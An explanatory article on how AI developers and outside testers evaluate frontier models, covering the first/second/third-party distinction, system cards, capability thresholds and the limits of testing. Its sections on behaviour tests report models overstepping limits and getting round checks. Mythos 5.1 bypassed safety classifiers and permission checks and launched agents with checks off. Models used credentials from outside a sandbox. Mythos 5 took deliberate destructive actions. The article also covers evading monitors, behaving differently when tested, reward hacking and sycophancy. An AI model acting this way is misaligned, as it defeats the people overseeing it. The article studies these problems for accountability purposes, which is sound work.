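# How AI companies test their own models, and how they use contracted testers

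## What are first-party, second-party and third-party testing?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models test them before and after release to learn what the models can do, how they behave and whether people could use them to cause harm. The largest companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make general-purpose models. A single model can write prose and computer code, answer questions about medicine or chemistry, and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that such systems face less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Before a model's release, outsiders can usually test it only if the developer lets them.

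In first-party testing, a company tests a model it built. In second-party testing, the company selects outside testers, who work under an agreement with the company whether or not it pays them. In third-party testing, the testers need neither the company's money nor its permission.

Microsoft's internal AI red team does first-party testing, which its director described at a workshop covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). OpenAI arranged second-party testing when it worked with more than 100 outside testers before launching GPT-4o, according to its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of third-party testing: Gender Shades, an audit of facial recognition by the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group. Before that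 audit, the US government's standards institute had not measured differences between demographic groups in its regular tests of such software, so for years it missed that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men.

### What the tests measure

An evaluation is a structured test of a model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine countries and the European Union), defines it as a set of tasks presented to a model. Brundage and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses AI systems or the organisations that run them.

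Evaluations measure three things. Capabilities are what a model can do, such as answer graduate-level science questions or break into a computer. Behaviour is how a model tends to act, and specialists call tests of it propensity evaluations. Safeguards are technical measures developers add to stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. Good results on one do not guarantee good results on another. For example, a model with a dangerous ability may refuse a direct request to use it but comply when the user rewords the request.

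The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, describes the methods that it uses as a government tester, a public body that tests models with public money:

- Automated evaluations put many questions to a model, and software grades the answers against rubrics that experts wrote.
- Agent evaluations give the model tools and a task with many steps, such as finding a hidden piece of text in a target computer.
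- Human uplift studies compare people who use the model with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search.
- Red-teaming is a deliberate search for failures by people or programs acting as adversaries. The Institute's experts either work through the steps of a set scenario, such as a particular crime, or start from a broad goal like making a lot of money and see how far the model can take it.

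The Institute expects its lightest automated tests to take a few days, and full expert red-teaming and uplift studies to take several weeks. A tester's deadline therefore partly determines which methods it can use.

A low score on any of these tests may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the tester failed to bring it out. Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show its full ability in a test. The AI Security Institute lists several techniques: rewriting the prompts, adjusting the model's settings, training it further on similar tasks, getting around its safeguards, and building software around it that supplies tools or repeated attempts. Elicitation can inflate a score if testers practise on the tasks they later use for the test, so the Institute uses separate tasks for practice and testing. It concedes that it is still far from being able to claim that it draws out as much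 ability as a well-motivated attacker might.

A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training. According to the OECD entry, the outside testers of GPT-4o had several checkpoints over several months, from different stages of training and of work on the safeguards. A finding about an early checkpoint may not hold for the model later released to the public.

Developers publish their test results in a report called a system card. A safety framework is a developer's written policy linking test results to required safeguards. According to a report on outside assessment by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, a developer usually starts by testing whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to give substantial help with developing biological weapons. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining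 risk is acceptable.

### Where the terms come from

The three terms come from auditing, and Raji and colleagues set out the convention. In a first-party audit, a company audits its own products. In a second-party audit, a party that has a contract with the company does the checking or hires someone to do it. For example, a public body that buys facial recognition software might test it for bias. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body does the audit, usually against standards that someone else set in advance.

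Writers on AI policy changed the meaning of "second-party". In 2023 three US advocacy groups, Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, used it for auditing by "contracted vendors", as opposed to "internal" first-party auditing, and warned that schemes built on either tend to strengthen the leading companies. The passage appears in a footnote to *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes a spectrum from in-house through contracted to independent evaluation, and credits it to a 2024 paper, also led by Longpre, on legal protection for people who test AI systems.

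The change of meaning matters because the two kinds of tester have different incentives. A customer who audits a supplier has good reason to look for faults, since they will affect the customer. A vendor that works for the developer has the developer as its customer.

Usage is still unsettled. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) applies "second-party" to an audit by another team in the same organisation, by a related organisation or by a customer, if the auditor works from internal information. By that definition, a company's separate safety team would count as a second party.

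### Five questions that place a test on the scale

Raji and colleagues conclude from this confusion that people should look at the arrangements behind an audit, whatever its label. They compare audit schemes by scope, independence, the auditor's privileges, professional standards and what happens to the results. For AI testing, the five questions that matter most are who chose the tester, who pays, who sets the scope, who controls access and who decides on publication.

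It matters who chooses and pays the tester because a developer could pick a lenient one, or a tester could go easy on a paying client. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that would stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and compulsory disclosure of financial ties. The scope of the testing also matters because it determines which dangers go unexamined. Raji and colleagues note that critics faulted internal audits at Twitter and Facebook for concentrating on fairness at the expense of harder-to-define problems such as privacy and misinformation.

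Testers with more access to a system are often less independent of its developer. A company that assesses its own system has the relevant material to hand, as NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) observes, but may be more forgiving than an outsider. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments rely on publicly available information and products. Developers that give outsiders more access typically do so through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. A contracted tester accepts the developer's conditions to see more than an outsider could. An embedded evaluator, who works on the developer's premises or systems with some of the access that staff have, gives up more independence for still more access.

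The hiring-software company HireVue commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA, and reports of that audit conflicted. Raji and colleagues treat the conflict as evidence that a company can distort hired consultants' work when it controls how the findings are published. There is also a case for some confidentiality. NTIA records an industry group's view that companies would look less hard for problems if they had to publish their internal assessments.

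The table gives typical answers for five cases. Individual agreements vary.

| Case | Who chose the tester? | Who pays? | Who sets the scope? | Who controls access? | Who decides on publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Paid red-teaming firm | Developer | Developer | Developer, by contract | Developer | Developer, by contract |
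| Unpaid nonprofit, invited by the developer | Developer | The nonprofit's funders | Both, by negotiation | Developer | Both, by agreement |
| Government tester | Government, with the developer's consent | Taxpayers | Government, within the access it has | Developer, unless a law grants access | Both, by agreement |
| Academic using the public product | The academic | University or research funder | The academic | Developer, through the product and its terms of use | The academic |

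The rows for the internal team and the paid firm are nearly the same. The firm brings an outside perspective and perhaps rare expertise, but the developer keeps almost as much formal control. The academic is independent of the developer in everything except access. This is a serious limit, because a public product reveals little about how the developer trained the model or what a version without safeguards could do. Speakers at the Stanford HAI workshop also wanted legal protection for people who test without an invitation.

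A government tester is harder to classify. The AI Security Institute chooses which risks to examine, including chemical and biological misuse and cyberattacks, and does not depend on developers' fees. But it needs the companies' cooperation to test models before release. Its tests of products already on the market are much closer to third-party testing.

### Why companies call contracted work "third-party"

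Developers rarely use the term "second-party". In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, which had tested its models before release, as "independent third party labs". In a post on external testing, OpenAI wrote that third-party assessors add an independent layer of evaluation, and discussed the confidentiality and publication terms that govern their work. It still used the phrase "independent, trusted third party evaluations" in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

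This usage comes from auditing, where a body that a company engages specifically to audit it counts as a third party. Raji and colleagues give the example of Facebook, which engaged the nonprofit Business for Social Responsibility to assess the human rights impact of its entry into Myanmar. Government bodies also use these terms loosely. NTIA uses "independent evaluations" as shorthand for "independent external third-party evaluations", and the AI Security Institute calls itself a third-party evaluator.

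But "third-party" is often used broadly. At the Stanford workshop, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI applied it to the red-teaming that her company solicits, its partnerships with government institutes and the outside research that it funds. The Frontier Model Forum also counts work by experts who design tests for a developer's own use when its staff lack the knowledge or time. It even allows a company's own employees to take part in one form of third-party assessment, in which assessors choose their own methods, if they are sufficiently independent of the team that ran the original tests. In that case, the term describes a degree of separation from the original testers. Readers who take it to mean independence from the developer will be misled, and the companies have little reason to correct them.

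### The unpaid but invited tester

Scholars of auditing would disagree about how to classify a nonprofit that tests an unreleased model at the developer's invitation, signs a confidentiality agreement and takes no fee. *AI auditing* (2024) defines an internal auditor as one with some contractual relationship with its target, so the confidentiality agreement makes the nonprofit internal. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) reserves "third-party" for auditors, including nonprofits, whom the audited organisation did not hire. The nonprofit meets that definition if hiring means payment. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) counts work by outside contractors as self-assessment unless robust safeguards against conflicts of interest are in place.

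The disagreement is about whether a tester depends on the developer for its fee or for permission to test. The fee is a serious concern, because a firm that lives on contracts can't risk losing a developer's goodwill the way an organisation that lives on donations can. But a nonprofit set up to test unreleased models still needs developers to give it access to the next one. An agreement can also limit the time, scope and publication of an assessment even when no one is paid. Brundage and colleagues find that developers can substantially influence all three whenever an assessment involves non-public information.

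In the table, the unpaid nonprofit differs from the paid firm in who pays and in having a say over scope and publication, but the developer still chooses the tester and controls access. That is a good reason to class the nonprofit as a second-party tester, while recording that it is unpaid. The same reasoning applies to testers who volunteer. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply for early access to the company's next models, but they still needed OpenAI's approval.

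## How does a developer test its own model before release?

The developer's own staff do most of the testing before a release. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in-house, according to the *System Card* (2026) it published for them on 1 September. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic sells Fable to the general public and blocks it from some work in biology and cybersecurity. It offers Mythos, which has looser safeguards in those fields, to vetted individuals and organisations.

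In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute says that developers test a model, fix problems and test it again before deciding whether to release it. The stages below therefore overlap, and a model may go through some of them several times.

### Tests during training

Anthropic first trains a Claude model on a large mix of web pages, other datasets and text that other models generated. It then trains the model further to act as an assistant with the values the company wants. This stage usually includes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards good results. Anthropic saves checkpoints during training, which it calls snapshots, and can test any of them. A fault found in an early snapshot is easier to fix than one found the week before launch.

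Developers can also examine the training itself. The Mythos 5.1 card has a section on signs in the training data that the model was reasoning about its grader, and another on lying and reward hacking. In reward hacking, a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing the task. A model that is often rewarded for this in training may also do it when customers use it.

If the problems are serious enough, a developer can stop training. OpenAI paused a large RL run in 2026 and restarted it on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs when it described the pause.

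### Tests of dangerous capabilities

A model may refuse a task that it is able to do, so developers often run capability tests on a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual safeguards. For example, Anthropic has a test in which a model plans and runs a simulated covert influence campaign. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports that a helpful-only variant of the model did better on this test than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1.

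Anthropic tests Mythos to learn what the underlying model can do, and Fable to learn what the public will get. Results in the Mythos 5.1 card come from the final snapshots unless otherwise noted.

Elicitation includes removing the safeguards, and in some fields it also requires people who know how to use the model well. Anthropic automates some of its biological and chemical tests and has people run others. Elicitation matters most here because the developer often wants to conclude that a model can't do something, and a badly run test would also seem to show that it can't.

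The safety framework then determines the consequences of the results. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. The table shows five thresholds from these frameworks and the latest verdict on each. The verdicts on Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, come from *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review that quotes the system card at length. It is by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), a blogger who reviews most major system cards. The verdict on GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

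| Threshold | What a model must be able to do | Latest verdict | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 (chemical and biological) | Meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon | Mythos 5.1 can | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons | Mythos 5.2 falls short | thezvi |
| Anthropic, AI research | Replace the company's researchers, or double the pace of its AI progress | Mythos 5.2 fell short at release; Anthropic declared the threshold met a day later, because of what it expected from future models | thezvi |
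| Anthropic, cyber Tier 2 | Run whole cyber operations alone, develop new means of attack and adapt to keep its foothold | Mythos 5.2 falls short | thezvi |
| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Find unknown flaws and new ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, with no one guiding each step | GPT-6 Astra can | OpenAI |

Only the AI research threshold contains a number. The others describe an ability in words, so someone has to judge whether a model's test scores show that it could, for example, substitute for a rare expert.

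### Tests of behaviour

Researchers call a model aligned if it behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic's most comprehensive alignment test is an automated audit that puts the model through simulated scenarios and scores its behavior. The audit of Opus 5.5 used roughly 2,000 scenarios, according to Franzen (2026), *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*. The scores cover faults such as misleading users, helping with misuse, ignoring explicit limits and claiming to have finished work that isn't done.

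According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents to its tests for Opus 5.5. Impossible tasks test honesty well because the model can only admit failure or cheat.

Test results are usually mixed. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour but better than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Opus 5, but was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints. Anthropic documented these results and released the model.

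Staff also use the model in their own work before release, and the company monitors this use. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks this way, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, the model launched helper agents with permission checks switched off. Such cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate aim. Anthropic found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test).

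Anthropic also tests how well a model could evade monitoring if it tried to. Of the models it had tested, Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable at controlling the content of its written reasoning and at completing side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### Tests of safeguards

A developer that finds a dangerous ability usually keeps it in the model and tries to control who can use it. To protect against cyber misuse, OpenAI says it trains the model to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers (programs that screen for harmful use), and looks for abuse afterwards so that it can disrupt the people responsible. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's internal activity.

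Safeguards can fail by letting harmful requests through or by blocking harmless ones, so developers measure both. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5.5 rarely refused harmless requests. It gave harmless answers to single harmful requests slightly less often than Opus 5 did, and most of the difference came from questions about illegal substances. Over longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons and got worse on surveillance and influence operations. When it worked as an agent without the extra safeguards that customers get, it refused malicious requests least often of the models compared.

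Testers also look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the safeguards. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in Opus 5.5, but temporarily set a wider safety margin while it worked on its classifiers' false alarms. Such margins also block some legitimate requests. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and it says the safeguards are equally robust, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

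### Review, release and the system card

*Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, describes how Anthropic decided what its test results meant as of February 2026. One team tested for specific capabilities, and a second, the Alignment Stress Testing team, reviewed and criticised its work. The case then went to an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer, and finally to the chief executive, Dario Amodei. When the tests could not rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached a threshold for automated AI research, the company relied on a survey of its own employees.

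A second team can catch errors that the first has an interest in overlooking. But everyone in this chain, which ends with the head of the company, works for a business that makes money when it releases models.

Developers usually decide which safeguards a model needs as well as whether to release it. Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 to be below CB-2 but still gave it the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.1. It also sells one model as both Fable and Mythos, each with different safeguards, so that the public can use most of its capabilities.

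Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. OpenAI's cards are much shorter, and thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, calls one of them stingy by comparison. Even a long card may lack the information an outsider would need to check the work. NPR found that cards can give little detail on how developers reached their results, and Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce told NPR that transparency was "quite poor overall".

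Cards also change after publication. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and noted on 22 September that it had updated some of its alignment tests, according to the change log in OpenAI (2026). Astra's results on the new versions are in an appendix.

After release, developers watch for misuse and for behaviour that their tests missed, and sometimes revise earlier conclusions. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

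### A worked example: Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). As before, the two share one underlying model. Anthropic had to assess that model against three capability thresholds and judge how risky its behaviour was.

**Biology.** Teams used Mythos 5.2 to work on demanding research scenarios, and graders scored their reports. One scenario was about bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and another was about rare earths. The graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports produced with Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

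These figures, which suggest a lot of help, are estimates of work that nobody did. The feasibility scores were much lower, and no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10. Anthropic also found that the model cited literature of only shallow relevance and overestimated how new its ideas were. It concluded that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2. thezvi agrees, but complains that nobody outside the company knows what score would have changed the verdict. Without such a score, Anthropic can explain away each small rise.

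**AI research.** Anthropic asks whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's own AI progress. For Mythos 5.2, it estimated a factor of 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Of 100 fits of the underlying statistical model, 32 gave a factor of 2 or more. Anthropic also reported that an early version of the model solved a clear majority of its internal research tasks, each equivalent to about a month of unpublished academic work.

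At release, Anthropic said it believed that using the model did not double its progress. The central estimate supports this, but it is quite uncertain. The next day, Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold, in an update to its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. Its policy applies when the company observes or expects the specified acceleration, and Anthropic now expected that acceleration from future models. thezvi argues that current models had already crossed the threshold. The measurements can't settle that dispute, but the filing makes the release-day assessment look out of date even when it was published, because the company's expectations are unlikely to have changed overnight.

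**Cybersecurity.** Anthropic tested whether its models could rediscover 1,829 published software flaws. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, found 81.3%. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of 869 tasks (39%), and some of the rest have no solution. Scores on an older test, ExploitBench, were close to the maximum. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 was below Tier 2 because it could not run complete operations alone while developing new means of attack. No single score here measures that ability, so this conclusion also rests on judgement.

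**Behaviour.** Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, that it had deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping. Help Net Security lists how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
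| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as low. To support this rating, it updated an earlier eight-claim argument and noted what had changed since the previous model. According to thezvi, the new model's greater ability to act covertly weakened some of the claims, but Anthropic held that the remaining evidence was more than enough. Updating an old argument saves work when releases come every few weeks, but a developer may dismiss each change as too small to overturn the conclusion when the changes together should overturn it.

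### How OpenAI handled GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI and Anthropic reached opposite verdicts on models with similar scores. GPT-6 Astra solved 100% of ExploitBench and 42.4% of ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI declared that Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 scored about three percentage points lower on ExploitGym, and Anthropic placed it below Tier 2.

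The two companies may have run the test differently, and their thresholds differ. OpenAI's is whether a model can find and exploit new flaws across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance, while Anthropic's is whether it can carry out complete operations on its own. Astra crossed its threshold and the other model didn't, but the scores don't show that Astra was far more dangerous.

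Both companies then released their models with restrictions. OpenAI strengthened its protections and blocked exploit creation at launch, but planned to give trusted users wider access later. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI also disclosed that Astra's written reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than GPT-5.6's.

### What insiders can do that outsiders usually cannot

The nonprofit METR disclosed that it had 10 business days to test Opus 5.5 before release and used five tasks (METR, 2026). It had access through an API, a channel for sending a model requests and receiving its answers. Anthropic's staff could work with the model throughout its development, so they could test a saved version, change the training and test again, which outsiders with a fixed period of access can't do.

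A developer's own testers can also find out how a fault arose. If a model cheats on a coding task, they can search the training data for tasks that rewarded cheating, while an outsider with API access can only see that the model cheated.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers often show outside users only a summary of this reasoning, or none of it, but their own staff can read it in full. Staff can also examine the model's internal activity for signs of what it is processing. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, which sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. The analysis indicated that the model represented these actions as transgressions while it carried them out, which is more worrying than if it had taken them by mistake. Testers could not have learned this from the model's answers alone.

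A developer also has the advantage of being able to retrain its model. It can make a helpful-only version, train the model on tasks similar to a test to find the limits of its ability, or remove a fault and check that it is gone. These advantages allow internal teams to test more thoroughly than outsiders can, but how thoroughly they do so depends on what the company asks of them.

### The technical limits

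Better access doesn't solve the problems of the tests themselves, and several of these have grown as models have improved.

One problem is saturation, which occurs when models score so close to the maximum that the test can't distinguish them. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, and would have scored the same if it were twice as capable. Scores on ExploitGym can still rise, but developers need a steady supply of harder tests, and in some fields they have run out. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi described Anthropic's tests of autonomous AI work as fully saturated by July 2026, so the verdict depended on judgement.

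Saturation can also make a worrying score inconclusive. The helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and measured influence on simulated people. Both objections are reasonable, but a company should say before testing which result it would accept as evidence of risk. Otherwise, it can take reassurance from a low score and still discount a high one.

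Weak elicitation may have lowered the scores in the biology exercise with Mythos 5.2. Teams reported significant operational problems, and Anthropic attributed some of them to the product and its tools, not necessarily to the model. A determined group with a better set-up might have produced more feasible plans. Simple mistakes can also distort scores. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, 19 days after release and said it had misconfigured the original test. A similar mistake in a weapons test could put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

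#### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 had significant awareness of being tested but did not always express it, so counting how often a model mentions a test underestimates its awareness.

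This complicates the best result in the worked example, where the rate of sandbox-breaking fell from 39% for Mythos 5 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Better training may explain the whole fall, but Mythos 5.2 may also have broken the sandbox less often because it suspected a test. The sandbox had an obvious weakness and the task was impossible without using it, which looks a lot like a test, and the model with one of the lowest rates was also unusually likely to suspect one. The published figures don't show how much each explanation contributed.

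Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that developers are "losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where the models believe no one is watching. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research is less worried, and told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of their own long-term goals. To address the problem, Anthropic combines its tests with other evidence, including monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, outside testing and analysis of the model's internals. This is sensible because a model would have to evade all of these checks at once. The approach helps less if the model's written reasoning is also becoming harder to monitor, as OpenAI found with Astra.

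#### AI graders

People can't read thousands of long transcripts in the days before a launch, so developers use AI models to grade them. thezvi wrote that Claude had done most of the evaluating of Opus 4.6. A grader from the same family as the model under test may share its blind spots. If both learned that a certain shortcut is acceptable, the grader will pass it and a second grader from the family will agree, so the developer learns little from their agreement.

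Anthropic checks for some of this. The Mythos 5.1 card has sections on possible blind spots in the automated audit and on self-recognition bias. It also includes Claude's own review of the alignment assessment, though Claude belongs to the model family being assessed. Having people, or another company's model, regrade a sample of transcripts would be a stronger check.

#### From the test to the released product

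Even a sound test result may not hold outside the setting in which the tester obtained it. Mythos 5.1 used material from outside the sandbox in 21% of the scenarios Anthropic built to provoke escapes. When Anthropic monitored its own internal use of the model, it flagged fewer than 0.01% of outputs for working around safeguards. These figures measure different things, and we can't tell from either one how often the model will misbehave for a customer with unusual tools and a badly written task.

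METR's findings for the Mythos 5.2 card also came from an early version of the model, which was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. That difference made the test more cautious, but later training can also add abilities or weaken safeguards. A developer can reduce the problem by leaving time to repeat its main tests on the final snapshot.

The finished product also differs from the tested model because other models answer some requests. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request about cybersecurity, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and when it blocks one about biology, Opus 5 does. A customer may therefore use three models without knowing it, and the tests of Fable's underlying model cover only one of them.

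## What makes a company test its own model more or less thoroughly?

Some AI companies publish long accounts of how they tested a new model for dangerous abilities, and others publish nothing. Outsiders rarely see the tests, so comparisons depend on what each company discloses. A company that tests carefully but publishes little looks the same in these comparisons as one that hardly tests.

### How much practice varies

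The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compares companies twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. One of the six areas they graded was risk assessment, which includes tests for dangerous capabilities, elicitation and outside checks. The last column of the table shows what each company had published about testing its main model for biological and chemical weapons risk.

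| Company | Model | Overall score (top grade is 4.3) | Risk assessment | Published biological and chemical tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.66 | C+ | Detailed |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 2.28 | C+ | Detailed |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.01 | C+ | Detailed |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 1.32 | D+ | Detailed |
| Z.ai | GLM 5 | 0.88 | F | No details |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen 3.5 Max | 0.87 | F | None mentioned |
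| xAI | Grok 4.1 | 0.65 | D- | Results, but no risk level assigned |
| DeepSeek | V4 | 0.47 | F | None mentioned |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | 0.33 | F | None mentioned |

The four companies at the top ran their biological tests differently. Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probe Opus 4.7. In one test, OpenAI asked GPT-5.5 three questions about each of 52 laboratory protocols and compared the model's answers with those of 12 people with PhDs. Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark without safeguards would substantially help an attacker, so it added them and judged the remaining risk acceptable. Google DeepMind changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after its last round of safety tests, though it described the changes.

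According to the reviewers, none of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the model in the table, although Google DeepMind used early results from an outside laboratory's trial. These trials take weeks, so a company in a hurry is more likely to skip them than to skip an automated test that runs overnight.

The institute graded the companies without being able to check their claims, and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer its survey. The overall score also covers matters other than testing, such as military work and whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, so the risk assessment grade is a better measure of how thoroughly a company tests.

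Mistral, which lets users download and modify its models, objected that the index did not suit its approach, according to AFP's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. That may be fair for some of the indicators, but it is a weak reason to publish no tests of dangerous capabilities. A developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so it has more need than its competitors to find problems before release.

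#### Testing for social harms

A company that tests thoroughly for one kind of harm may neglect another. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined reporting on bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. They scored 186 reports that developers published at model release and 248 sources that appeared later. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from people outside the company that built the model, mostly academics and the operators of public leaderboards. The sample left out tests that outsiders ran in cooperation with developers, because those dealt with other subjects, such as biosecurity.

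A report scored 0 on a subject for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to interpret the results. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, while outside sources averaged 2.64.

Some of this gap comes from how the researchers built the sample. They searched for outside studies by subject, so a study usually entered the sample because someone had chosen to evaluate that subject. A developer's report entered because the developer had released a model, and it scored 0 on every subject it left out. The scores also measure how fully people reported a test, not how good the test was. But the developers' average is low even without the comparison to outside studies, since a typical release report scored below the level of a vague mention.

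Google averaged 1.30 on these subjects, Meta 1.18, DeepSeek 0.77, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. Anthropic scored lower than DeepSeek here, although the *AI Safety Index* gives Anthropic its highest overall score and DeepSeek an F for risk assessment. The two comparisons cover different models and dates, but the reversal is too large to ignore. Anthropic publishes a great deal about weapons and misaligned behaviour, and much less about privacy or environmental impact.

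Reporting has also become less detailed. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early models, including Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only vaguely for its latest model in the sample. Reuel and colleagues found similar declines at Google and Anthropic. Across all developers, the average score fell from 1.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.28 for the 22 released in the second quarter of 2025, then recovered to 0.66 in the next quarter. New developers with weak reporting may account for part of the fall, but established companies also reported less than they used to.

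#### Smaller developers and startups

Much less is known about smaller companies. In the same study, among those that train their own models, Cohere averaged 1.00, ahead of OpenAI, while Stability AI averaged 0.48, Mistral 0.32 and AI21 Labs 0.29. Size alone therefore does not determine how much a company reports, but it probably matters, since one interviewee from a nonprofit developer blamed a lack of research staff. Reuel and colleagues interviewed only ten people and acknowledge that the group did not represent small organisations. They also found that outside evaluators concentrate on popular models, so it may be that no one tests a little-known model thoroughly.

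There is even less evidence on startups that build products on other companies' models. Wang argues in *Why serious AI builders are skipping third-party evals* that these startups increasingly build private evaluations from their own users' behaviour, to learn whether people come back, abandon a task or come to trust the product. Wang co-founded a startup, Kaon AI, so his opinion is informed but not impartial, and he gives no figures to support it. If he is right, these startups may test their products constantly but not for safety.

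The two aims can conflict, because a product that flatters its users may keep them coming back. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that OpenAI's own tests failed to catch that a 2025 update had made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with and praise its users. A startup that measured only whether users returned might have counted that update as an improvement. The company that built the underlying model can't make up for the startup's limited testing, because it often knows little about who will use the startup's product or for what.

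### Release races

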